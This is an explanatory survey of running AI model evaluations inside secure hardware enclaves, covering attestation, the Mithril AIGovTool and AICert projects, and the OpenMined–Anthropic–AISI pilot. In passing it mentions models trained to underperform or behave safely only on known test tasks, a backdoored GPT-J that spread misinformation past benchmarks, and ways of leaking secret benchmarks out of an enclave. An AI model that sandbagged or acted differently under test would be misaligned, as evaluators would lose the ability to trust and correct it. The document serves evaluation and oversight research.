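# Demonstrations of AI model evaluation inside secure hardware enclaves

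## The secrecy problem in model testing and how an enclave addresses it

A secure hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates, so that by design even the machine's operator cannot read it. Since late 2023, several groups have used enclaves to test AI models without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. A test that hides both is called a double-blind evaluation. Three roles recur in this work. The model owner holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The evaluator brings the test, usually a set of prompts and some code for scoring the answers. The host runs the machine. One organisation may fill two roles, as when a developer hosts the test of its model on its own cloud.

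### Two secrets and one machine

The easiest way to test a proprietary model is to send it questions through the developer's interface, but this puts the questions on the developer's servers in plain text. The developer could then include them in the next model's training data, by accident or on purpose, which would spoil the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a worse possibility, in which a developer that knows the tasks trains its model to underperform on them or to behave safely only on those tasks.

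Running the model on the evaluator's machines keeps the questions private but requires the developer to hand over the weights, which cost a great deal to produce and which a thief could misuse. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

In practice the parties have relied on contracts and on promises not to log the prompts. Developers may well keep those promises, but the evaluator cannot check, and one forgotten debugging log would be enough to leak the prompts by accident. Staff of Google and of OpenMined, the non-profit whose software the paper uses, helped write *Double Blind Evals*, so they have an interest in finding promises inadequate, though the point holds regardless of who makes it.

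### How far into the model a test reaches

Secrecy is a separate matter from access, meaning how much of the model the evaluator can work with. The usual terms come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, fixed their meaning for AI:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer).
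- White-box access covers everything: weights, activations, gradients (which show how the output would shift if the weights or inputs changed) and the ability to fine-tune, that is, to train the model further.

The same paper defines an intermediate level of access, called "de facto white-box", in which the evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In the paper's comparison of techniques, black-box access is enough for test sets and hand-written attacks, while gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms need at least de facto white-box access. Of the techniques it lists, only copying the parameters requires full white-box access, so an evaluator with de facto access loses very little.

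The boundaries between these levels of access are not sharp. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, count much layer-by-layer inspection as grey-box work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written-out reasoning. They list enclaves among the tools that could allow deeper access without exposing the weights. But how much an evaluator can access inside an enclave depends on the code the parties agree to run, which may be only a plain question-and-answer test.

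### What happens inside an enclave

The design assumes a dishonest host. Trask and colleagues explain that such a host could read the data passing through its machines, or run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. The design uses memory encryption to guard against the host reading the data and attestation to guard against a substituted program.

On current server processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology, the enclave is an entire virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares its physical hardware with others. Each time the enclave starts, the processor generates a new encryption key, and a circuit in its memory controller encrypts data sent to the memory chips. No software, including the host's, can read the key, which disappears when the enclave stops. Software running inside the enclave adds a second layer of encryption to data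 the enclave writes to disk.

An enclave's protections are worthless if the wrong program is inside, so the machine measures each piece of software as it loads. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single byte of the file. In *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give an example with three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system kernel before starting that. No layer can rewrite the record of its own measurement.

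The processor puts these measurements into an attestation report and signs it with a key derived from secrets burned into the chip at the factory. The manufacturer publishes certificates for those keys, so an outsider can confirm that a genuine chip signed the report.

A genuine report could still be an old one, recorded when the enclave was running trustworthy software and replayed later. To rule this out, the person checking sends a fresh random value, called a nonce, and the processor includes it in what it signs. If the right nonce comes back, the report was signed after the nonce was sent. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the measurements in the report may be older than the signature, and that the machine's state can change just after signing.

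At start-up, the enclave creates a temporary pair of encryption keys and places the public one in the report. Only this enclave can decrypt what a party encrypts with that key. Each party compares the measurements with the values it expects and releases its data only if they all match. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a reference design in which the encrypted weights are kept on ordinary storage and a key server releases the decryption key once it has verified the report.

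A matching hash proves that the enclave is running a particular file, but not what that file does. To find out what it does, someone has to read the source code and confirm that the file was built from it. A reproducible build makes this confirmation possible because anyone can compile the same source and get an identical file with an identical hash. The lowest layers cannot be checked this way because the processor makers keep their firmware closed. Trask and colleagues consider that tolerable, since the firmware is the same for every customer and a host cannot tailor it to one victim.

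The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold: the hardware, firmware, operating system and application. With an enclave, the user no longer has to trust the host alone, but does have to trust that the host and the chip maker will not collude and that the trusted computing base has no exploitable flaw. Researchers have found such flaws more than once.

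Large models run on graphics processors, which lie outside the main processor's protection. A confidential GPU such as NVIDIA's H100 extends that protection to the graphics processor. NVIDIA publishes few details of how this works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it largely by intercepting traffic. The GPU cannot form an enclave alone and must pair with one on the main processor. The two encrypt the data they exchange. Inside the GPU the data is unencrypted, but a hardware firewall blocks the host from the region of memory that holds it. The GPU signs its own attestation report with a factory-set identity. Sources disagree about the newer Blackwell generation: *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says its GPU memory is encrypted, whereas *CloakLM* (2026) says the memory is access-controlled but unencrypted. Both say that Blackwell encrypts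 the links between GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared inference on a machine with eight Blackwell GPUs with the protection on and off. They measured an overhead of about 1–3% when inference was well configured and 30–40% with stock software. Both work for a confidential-computing company, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

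### A generic run

Stripped of product names, the procedure that Trask and colleagues propose goes roughly like this.

1. The model owner and the evaluator agree on the test. The owner prepares weights and inference code (the program that runs the model), and the evaluator prepares prompts and scoring code. They settle who will receive which results. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can give the other a mock model or mock prompts to develop against.
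2. The host starts an enclave with the agreed software. Often one of the two parties rents the machine from a cloud company. Renting it confers one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party sends its own nonce, receives an attestation report, and checks the signature, the nonce and the measurements. It can work out the expected measurements by rebuilding the software, or leave the rebuilding to someone it trusts.
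4. If the check succeeds, each party sends its code and its secret asset over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The host carries the traffic and sees only ciphertext.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves or refuses it. Without both approvals nothing runs.
6. The enclave loads the model, puts the prompts to it and computes the scores.
7. The agreed results go to the agreed recipients, and the enclave shuts down.

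Most of this is routine engineering. Step 5 is where double-blind testing gets hard.

### Protection from the host is not protection from each other

The hardware protects the enclave from the host. In a double-blind evaluation, the model and the test prompts are both inside the enclave, where programs written by the two parties can access them. The model owner's inference code could therefore copy each prompt and send it to the owner, even if the memory encryption worked and the attestation report gave the correct hash of the program.

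The secrecy problem is manageable if everyone can read all the code. In the textbook case, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their balances. They inspect a short program that compares two numbers and prints a name, verify that the enclave is running it, and each enter a balance. Only the balances are secret in this case, but in a model evaluation some of the code is secret too, because inference code can reveal how the model is built and scoring code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for.

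There are two proposals for solving this problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would keep secrets out of the program. Their enclave runs a generic loader that treats the model's architecture as encrypted data, so all parties can audit both the source and the finished binary. They also warn that letting one party control the build is enough to break the assurance for the others. Trask and colleagues would instead let each side black out portions of its code, while a tool checks that the hidden portions call only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The generic loader requires the model owner to fit a proprietary system into a public program, while the approved list requires the evaluator to accept some code without reading it.

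Neither proposal fully addresses leaks through the test results, which must leave the enclave to be useful. Even without network access, hidden inference code could smuggle prompt text into a result that the model owner receives. Results can also reveal details of the model to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can be enough to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. The enclave therefore needs egress control, which means enforcing rules inside it on what may leave and how much. These rules become more important as access deepens, because an evaluator who may export unlimited activations is partway to exporting the model.

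### Four claims that need separate evidence

Descriptions of enclave tests tend to use a single word, such as "verified", to cover several assurances. Each assurance can fail independently, even when every signature is valid.

| Claim | What supports it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stayed secret | Memory encryption; release of the key only after the check; egress control | The evaluator's code or the agreed results carry information about the weights out |
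| The prompts stayed secret | The same protections, turned towards the model owner | The inference code copies prompts into something the owner can read |
| The agreed code ran | Measurement, nonce and reproducible build | Nobody read the code, or nobody can match the file to its source |
| The tested model is the one the public uses | A link between the weights in the enclave and the weights in service | The owner loads a different version for the test |

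Attestation bears directly on the claim about code. The two secrecy claims follow from it only if the code itself is harmless.

Showing that the tested model is the one the public uses requires evidence from outside the enclave. The enclave can hash the weights file it receives, which identifies the tested model, but the hash means little until something ties it to the model answering customers. Outsiders are poorly placed to establish that link. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that users of a text interface struggle to detect a substituted model, and suggested attested hardware as a remedy if providers adopt it. The difficulty seems to persist, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many of the available checks still assume a kind of access that customers of hosted models do not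 have.

### Questions for each demonstration

The demonstrations differ a good deal in what they put at risk, and the same six questions apply to all of them.

- Were the assets real secrets? Many trials use a proxy asset, a public model or dataset standing in for a confidential one. That can show that the software works, but it doesn't show that a company's security team would let the real thing in.
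- Who inspected the code? It matters whether both parties read everything, or whether one side accepted a sealed component on the other's word.
- Who checked the attestation? Birkholz and colleagues separate the verifier, who examines the report, from the relying party, who acts on the verdict. An evaluator who accepts a verdict from a service belonging to the host or the model owner is trusting that company again.
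- What left the enclave? A single score gives away far less than full transcripts or activations.
- How large was the model? One that fits on a single GPU avoids the problem of protecting traffic between several, and the largest models do not fit.
- What ties the tested model to the deployed one?

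## The Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security projects, 2023–2024

The earliest of these demonstrations came from a partnership between the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and Mithril Security, a Paris start-up that built open-source software for enclaves. They published two proofs of concept, AIGovTool in November 2023 and AICert in July 2024. AIGovTool kept a model's weights secret on someone else's machine, and AICert tied a model to a record of how its builder made it. An outside test could use both techniques, but neither project, as published, had an evaluator run safety tests on a hidden model.

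### AIGovTool: leasing a model to an untrusted borrower

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a custodian that owns a powerful model and a borrower that wants to run it on its own infrastructure. FLI's example is the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries. The custodian wants guarantees that the borrower cannot access the weights, that the usage figures it receives from the borrower are reliable, and that the borrower cannot remove the off-switch.

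The project used Intel SGX, which protects a region of one program's memory rather than a whole virtual machine. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the procedure. The borrower's machine starts an enclave that contains the server software but no model. The enclave contacts the custodian's server, which sends the encrypted model only after checking the enclave's attestation report.

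The usage telemetry is a query counter. The custodian sets a number of queries in advance, and the enclave checks that some remain before each inference. When they run out, the enclave requests more from the custodian's server, and the custodian grants or refuses them. Mithril and FLI describe this as measuring how much computing the borrower does, but the count is a rough proxy because one long query to a language model can use many times as much computing as a short one.

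The custodian triggers the off-switch by shutting down its server. The enclave then stops approving requests, and the borrower can no longer use the model. Cutting the network cable should not let the borrower get around this, since that would block the approvals too. The borrower also cannot delete the check from the software, because the altered program would have a different measurement and the custodian would never send it the model. However, an ordinary outage at the custodian's end would also stop the borrower's work.

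For the demo, Mithril loaded COVIDNet, a neural network that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It showed a user running out of queries, and then a user being refused after the custodian's server had closed. COVIDNet is public, so it stood in for a confidential model and no secret was at risk. The published instructions also put the "borrower's" enclave on a machine rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The demo showed that the controls work when everyone follows the procedure, but it did not include an attempt to steal the weights.

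FLI acknowledged that the system ran only on Intel processors, with no GPU, and wrote that it was not necessarily deployable as it stood, because of performance and "specific hardware attacks that need mitigation". The lack of GPU support alone rules out most models that anyone would want to test for dangerous capabilities. In *Mithril Security Summer Update*, a 2024 company review, Millet called it "quite unrealistic" to run large language models on the underlying software without GPU support.

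### BlindAI and its audit

AIGovTool was built on BlindAI, Mithril's existing server for running models inside SGX enclaves. BlindAI came with a client program for uploading, running and deleting models over an encrypted connection. Mithril had built BlindAI mostly to protect users' data from AI providers, and AIGovTool used the same protection for the provider's weights. AIGovTool added the custodian's server, the query budget and the off-switch.

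FLI mentioned in its announcement that the security firm Quarkslab had audited BlindAI. In this narrow audit, Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023) of Quarkslab reviewed known attacks on SGX, drew up a threat model, and tested the server-side components within a fixed amount of time. They reported eight findings, one of which was a low-severity vulnerability that let someone exhaust the server's memory by sending it several models. The other seven were informational, and the auditors found nothing critical or exploitable. Millet's later summary, that Quarkslab "found no vulnerabilities", slightly overstates the result.

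In an informational finding about attestation, the auditors noted that BlindAI always used a nonce of zero when it requested a signed report from Intel's signing component on the same machine. A nonce that never changes cannot show that a report is fresh. The auditors considered this bad practice, not an exploitable vulnerability.

The audit's omissions matter more here. It excluded the client, which the auditors said could "easily become an entrypoint for malicious actors" and should be hardened. It also covered BlindAI, so it gives no assurance about the budget or the off-switch that AIGovTool added. Mithril had already stopped maintaining BlindAI when AIGovTool was announced.

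### AICert: a signed record of how a model was made

The second project dealt with a model's origins. Publishing a model's training code and data does not prove that they produced its weights, and retraining cannot settle the matter because two runs on identical inputs can give different results. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that a provider could therefore misreport its training data or methods undetected. Mithril had already shown in 2023 how easily an altered model can circulate. As Millet recounts in *AICert v1.0*, the company modified an open model, GPT-J-6B, to spread misinformation and uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change.

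The proposed remedy was an AI bill of materials, a document listing the data, code and computing that went into a model, by analogy with a manufacturer's parts list. AICert generates one for a fine-tuning run and has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) sign it. A TPM is a security component, present in most servers, that holds signing keys and a set of registers for measurements. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of the boot registers. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM combines the old content with the new measurement and stores the hash of the two:

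new value = hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

The final value depends on every measurement and their order, so a program cannot erase the record of one that loaded before it.

Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* and the project's code repository, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), together give the whole chain:

1. AICert rents a virtual machine on Azure, by default one with an NVIDIA A100 GPU, and boots a fixed operating-system image. Registers 0 to 3 record the firmware, and register 4 records the kernel and start-up files. Registers 12 and 13 would record extra kernel options and extensions, and have to be zero.
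2. The AICert server hashes its own certificate into register 15.
3. The server downloads the base model and the training data and hashes these inputs into register 14. The configuration file has to name an exact version of each.
4. Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program, trains the model in a container with no outside connection, so it cannot fetch anything that the server has not measured.
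5. The server hashes the resulting weights into register 8.
6. The TPM signs all the register values, and AICert returns them as the bill of materials.

A user who receives the model can run a command that checks the signature and compares the boot registers with their expected values. Registers 8, 14 and 15 differ from run to run, so the user has to compare those hashes by hand. The expected register values come from building the operating-system image. The repository's instructions assign that step to the model's builder, so a sceptical user would want to rebuild the image independently. The figure for the amount of computing used comes from the training software, not the TPM, though Mithril argues that this is more accurate than an estimate from the GPU's peak speed and the training time.

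The sample run in the repository is small. It fine-tunes TinyLlama, a public model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 2,000 public examples.

### Why a TPM does not hide the weights

A TPM records and signs what a machine has loaded but does not encrypt the machine's memory. Millet explains in *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI* that anyone who controls the hypervisor, the cloud company's software that runs the virtual machines, can copy the memory of a machine protected this way, including the model weights. Mithril called the result an enclave, but it does not fit the usual definition because the operator can see inside. The training data was just as exposed, and Millet listed this among AICert's limitations.

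The cloud company's role goes further, because the TPM in AICert is a virtual device that the hypervisor presents to the machine, not a physical chip. Mithril Security states in its *AICert tech overview* that it treats the cloud provider as trusted. Aguirre and Millet's claim that modern hardware makes such records possible "without relying on a trusted third party" is therefore too strong for the system they built. Users no longer have to take the model builder's word, but they do have to rely on Microsoft. That may well be an improvement, because Microsoft has less reason to lie about somebody else's training run. The design also works with any GPU and, according to Mithril, does not slow training down.

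Aguirre and Millet list further limits. AICert covered fine-tuning but not training from scratch, ran only on Azure, and needed publicly available data. No third party had audited it or tested its robustness, and its repository carried a warning against using it in production. It also could not detect poisoned data or models. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement in the same article that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors". AICert can prove which dataset the builder used, but someone still has to inspect that dataset. The record includes only a hash of the base model, so if that model was already poisoned, the certificate would be accurate but would not reveal the poisoning.

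### What either would need to become an evaluation

Of the two projects, AIGovTool is closer to a demonstration of model evaluation inside an enclave. If the model's borrower were an evaluator, it could send test prompts to an enclave on its own machine without seeing the weights. The query budget would be a crude egress control, limiting how much the evaluator could learn about the model from bulk queries.

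The evaluator's prompts would be less secure. In the published workflow, only the custodian checks the attestation report. The enclave also routinely contacts the custodian's server, and the evaluator would need assurance that those messages contain only a count. The code is open, so an evaluator could read it and verify the report, but the project did not demonstrate this. A real evaluation would also need an agreed test, scoring code, a signed result that identifies the model and the test, and hardware able to run a large model.

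AICert does not keep model weights secret, but its chain of measurements would adapt easily to testing. The server could hash the model and the test into the input register, run the test where it now runs the fine-tuning, and hash the scores into the output register. *Welcome to AICert!*, the front page of Mithril Security's documentation, lists a similar feature called "benchmark linking" as coming soon. It would bind a model's weights to the benchmarks run on it. Mithril does not seem to have released it.

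The cloud company could still read the weights and the questions in an evaluation built this way. The evaluation would also need a stricter firewall. AICert's rules for the host machine block most traffic but allow outgoing DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into addresses, and a malicious program can hide data in those queries. This hardly matters when the model and data are public, but a secret benchmark could be leaked this way.

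AIGovTool kept model weights secret, and AICert linked a model to its history but did not prove that the public was being served that same model. The two were hard to combine because AIGovTool had no GPU support and AICert relied on the host, which an enclave is supposed to guard against. A confidential GPU would have let one machine do both jobs.

### The promised GPU version

In July 2024, Aguirre of FLI and Millet of Mithril named integration with Azure's confidential GPUs as the next step. In his summer review, Millet promised GPU support for AIGovTool by the end of the year and confidential fine-tuning for AICert within twelve months. Part of the groundwork existed. Millet wrote in his article on GPU stacks that Mithril had added support to its operating system for AMD's SEV-SNP, which the H100's confidential mode can use. Mithril had not released that code but offered early access on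 request.

Neither tool appears to have had a public release that runs on confidential GPUs. When an index copied the details of Mithril Security's *aigovtool* (2023) repository in April 2025, the code had not changed since the day of the announcement. A May 2025 copy of AICert's repository showed that its last change was on 25 June 2024, four weeks before FLI announced the project. In September 2025, the list of posts on Mithril Security's blog included no such release. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, from the research organisation RAND, described AICert as "still under development" as of August 2025, but the wording closely follows the repository's own warning and is weak evidence that anyone was working on it.

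Mithril Security had publicly changed direction before AICert came out. Sifted, a news outlet covering European start-ups, reported that Mithril's founder, Daniel Huynh, announced in early 2024 that the company would put its resources into LaVague, a tool for automating tasks in a web browser. Sifted also reported, citing two unnamed sources, that H Company, a French developer of AI agents, bought Mithril in the second half of 2024, and that Huynh joined H Company and later left. Neither he nor H Company replied to Sifted's questions. Mithril Security's website was still online in June 2026 and listed AICert and AIGovTool as products.

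Other developers have since taken up the bill of materials. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a newer open-source platform that generates one during training.

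## The OpenMined test with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024

In 2024 OpenMined used a confidential GPU to run a test in which two organisations each had something to keep private, which the Mithril projects had not attempted. Its partners were Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and is now called the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues described the pilot that November in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. To their knowledge, it was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. Four of the paper's authors came from Anthropic and one from AISI, so it is the participants' account of their own work.

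The test used public substitutes for the confidential model and data. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for an Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL Biology, a public set of questions and answers, were used in place of a confidential AISI test.

### What PySyft is for

OpenMined has been developing PySyft, an open-source Python library, since its founding in 2017. It lets researchers get answers from data they never see. OpenMined's 2023 essay *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* compares this with how the US government handles confidential statistics. Researchers travel to a federal data centre, leave their electronics outside, write their analysis on a secure computer and go home without the results. An employee then reviews the project, runs the code and sends them the output. Offering a fixed set of queries over the internet is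 cheaper, but the data's owner has to build something new for each new kind of question.

OpenMined's alternative is to give the researcher a mock asset, a fabricated version of the real model or dataset with the same format but none of the real content. The researcher writes code against the mock asset and sends the code to the owner, who either runs it on the real asset or refuses. Unlike a mock asset, which would exist alongside the real one in normal use, GPT-2 was a proxy asset that took the real one's place for the trial.

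*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how this worked with a single owner. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion loaded proprietary recommendation data onto a PySyft server. Outside researchers wrote code against mock data, Dailymotion approved the code, and the researchers found that the recommendation algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion's data was confidential, but the researchers did not need to keep anything secret from the company.

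When two owners each have a secret, neither wants to upload it to the other's server. They could use an intermediary they both trust, but an organisation that understands both businesses well enough to protect their data may well have a conflict of interest. OpenMined's 2023 essay proposed using an enclave as the intermediary. The enclave would run PySyft, and each owner could veto any use of its asset. The 2024 pilot tested this arrangement.

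### The machines

Anthropic and AISI each set up a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers on which shared software deploys and manages programs. The requirements were at least two machines, 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. Each cluster ran a Datasite, PySyft's server for storing assets and controlling their use. Anthropic's Datasite held GPT-2 and AISI's held the five rows, each with a mock version.

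The evaluation ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud in a confidential container, which is a program packaged with everything it needs to run and placed inside an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP protected the computation on the main processor, and the model ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Confidential computing on GPUs was still in public beta at the time.

The Datasites and the enclave then needed direct connections, so the parties had to change their firewall rules to admit each other's traffic. Security teams tend to dislike such changes. OpenMined says in its 2026 retrospective, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that avoiding new holes in a firewall is one of the practical problems it discovered through its pilots and partnerships.

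### From proposal to result

The pilot's procedure went as follows.

1. Each party puts its asset and a mock version on its own Datasite.
2. A researcher from either organisation inspects the mock assets and writes evaluation code. In the pilot AISI supplied the code, which fed questions from the dataset to the model.
3. The researcher submits the code with a set of policies. Input policies name the assets the code may use, output policies limit what it may release, and runtime policies govern the execution.
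4. Staff at both organisations review the code, the policies and the settings for the run. A shared log shows them every action taken in the project.
5. PySyft checks the enclave's attestation automatically. Staff can also check it themselves through an attestation service, and compare the values for each layer, from the start-up firmware to the application, with the ones they expect.
6. Both organisations sign the code and give final approval.
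7. The researcher starts the run. The enclave becomes tied to this project, and the Datasites send it the real assets over an encrypted channel.
8. The enclave runs the code and releases the results to the authorised recipients. In the pilot only the researcher who had started the run received them.
9. The enclave deletes what remains and shuts down.

OpenMined's user guide *Syft Code Policies* describes an input policy that ties approved code to one named asset, so the approval can't be reused on a different dataset. A standard output policy lets the code run only once. Neither policy restricts what the output contains, so code that returned an entire dataset would satisfy both if it ran once on the right asset. PySyft did not include such limits by default, so an owner who wanted to release only averages, or to cap the total information released, had to write a custom policy. Control over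 what data left the system therefore depended mostly on people reading the code.

PySyft makes some of the code review easier. OpenMined's *Code API (.code)* requires a submitted function to be self-contained, with no variables or helper functions defined elsewhere, so the reviewer has all of the researcher's own code in one place. But the pilot let researchers import third-party packages, and reading the function does not tell a reviewer what a large imported package does.

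OpenMined's tutorial *Propose the Research Study* describes a second safeguard in the ordinary single-owner procedure, in which the owner inspects the real result before the researcher receives it. This safeguard is hard to keep in a double-blind test. If Anthropic had inspected the output first, it would have seen the model's answers to a test that was meant to be secret, and those answers would reveal much about the questions. Because the results went only to the researcher, the code review was Anthropic's last chance to catch a leak.

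The attestation check also relied on companies with a role in the system, since it used Microsoft's and NVIDIA's attestation services. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write that the design does not require anyone to trust the cloud provider, and that anyone could run the attestation service instead. In the pilot, though, Microsoft both hosted the enclave and ran one of the services that verified it. A later user could choose a different arrangement.

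### How long it took

Creating, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The participants spent most of that time reaching agreement and only 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4%, waiting for the machines. Beers and Toner give a much longer time, under two hours.

| Time | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 min 3 s | Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues | Creating and approving the computation on a joint call, and running it |
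| 1 min 11 s (part of the 28 min 3 s) | Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues | Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and returning the results |
| Under two hours | Beers and Toner | Running the evaluation once the model and dataset were in the enclave |

Beers and Toner start the clock after the transfer, so their figure, as worded, should cover only part of the 71 seconds. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, but "under two hours" would be an odd way to describe so short a run. Beers and Toner may have meant a whole working session or a loose upper limit, but they do not break the figure down. The shorter times are the better guide because they come from the people who ran the pilot and their scope is clearer.

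The figures exclude preparation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues said they would judge the method by how much the participants trusted it, how much staff time it needed, and how long each organisation took to get internal approval for the pilot. They published no figure for the approvals, although an agency or company deciding whether to try the method would probably care more about weeks of internal sign-off than about half an hour on a call.

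They treat the half hour as their main finding and call for research into ways of avoiding it. Trask and colleagues later cited the pilot in *Double Blind Evals* to support the claim that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead, are now the main bottleneck. The claim may be right, but the pilot's timings are weak evidence for it. Running five rows through GPT-2 takes so little computing that nearly any human activity would look slow by comparison. A serious test might run thousands of long prompts through a far larger model and take hours. Review would also take longer if a real model were at risk, and the pilot cannot show whether review time or computing time would grow faster.

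### The overhead figure

The pilot did not measure the enclave's overhead. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues blame the 71-second wait on immature software, and say that GPU enclaves themselves reduce performance by less than 5%. To measure this they would have had to run the same job with the protection switched off, and they report no such run. They took the figure from elsewhere. The entry in their reference list has the wrong authors and title, but its link leads to a benchmark by Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*. Three of its four authors worked at Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing. (*Double Blind Evals* gives a similar figure and cites NVIDIA for it.)

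Zhu and colleagues ran three language models on an H100 paired with an AMD processor, with the protection on and off. Overhead stayed below 5% for most typical queries but depended on the size of the model. Throughput for a model with 8 billion parameters fell by 6.85% when the machine handled one request at a time and by 3.22% when it handled many at once. A model with 70 billion parameters showed no measurable loss. Most of the overhead comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU, so it shrinks as a percentage when the GPU has more computing to do.

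The largest version of GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters. If the trend continues below 8 billion parameters, the pilot's overhead was probably above 5%, although the run was so short that nobody would have noticed.

Other measurements on the H100 are less favourable. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a throughput loss of 4–8%, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. The models and software differ between tests, so these results do not refute the "under 5%" figure, but that figure applies to particular conditions rather than to the hardware in general.

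### What the pilot left open

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wanted to know whether two organisations could jointly approve a computation on assets that each wanted to keep from the other. They say the pilot was not about attestation, which other researchers had already explored. Even within that scope, the pilot left several problems unsolved.

The researcher could see the model's whole architecture. This was harmless for GPT-2, whose architecture is public, but a developer would usually want to keep its architecture secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain that better architectures help developers get the same performance with less computing, and that developers often omit the details from their technical reports for competitive reasons. OpenMined was working on a fix called deferred execution, in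 which the evaluator's program lists operations for the system to run later on a model the evaluator does not have.

Beers and Toner note that Anthropic also had access to the code AISI used to feed the questions to the model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues do not list this among the gaps, perhaps because their procedure depends on both sides reading the code. But Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators can have good reason to hide their methods and metrics as well as their questions. A developer that knows how an evaluator scores answers could train a model to score well without seeing the questions. According to Beers and Toner, OpenMined was developing a way for researchers to keep their code private too.

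The pilot used one GPU, but large models need many. An observer might learn something about the model from the timing of messages between the GPUs, even if the messages were encrypted. The parties would also need ways to track a long job and settle who pays for it. Beers and Toner wrote that the foundational research challenges had "already been addressed" and that scaling up would take engineering. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues wrote that the timing leak still needed research. Their more cautious view seems better founded. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks as an early supporter of PySyft.

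The participants also found the security evidence hard to read because it contained a lot of low-level technical detail. They asked for something simpler, like the lock icon a web browser shows for a secure connection. This would help, but evaluators would then have to trust whoever wrote the rules behind the icon, just as browser users trust the browser's maker to decide which certificates to accept.

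OpenMined had some warning of this problem. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on its software, draws on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics. The designer found that collaborations ran into trouble even when the enclave worked as intended, because people could not interpret the guarantees or were unsure how the system would enforce the agreed policies. The prototypes made in response included a page where the parties could discuss and vote on a proposed computation, and a simplified view of the process for people without technical training. These ideas informed the pilot, but the participants' feedback suggests that the problem remained.

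### Running the procedure with nothing to hide

Bucknall and colleagues offer a definition that helps in judging the pilot. Let P_M be the information that the model owner wants to keep private and R_M the information it requires from the evaluator, with P_E and R_E the same for the evaluator. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when both of these hold:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

A mutual privacy problem arises when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The parties in the pilot practiced a solution to this problem but did not face it themselves, because the model and the questions were both public.

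The pilot was useful as a rehearsal because it had not been obvious that all the pieces would work together across two organisations' networks. Staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic wrote a computation, approved it, ran it on a confidential GPU and got the results back to the right person. Each side also had a veto, though neither had much reason to use it.

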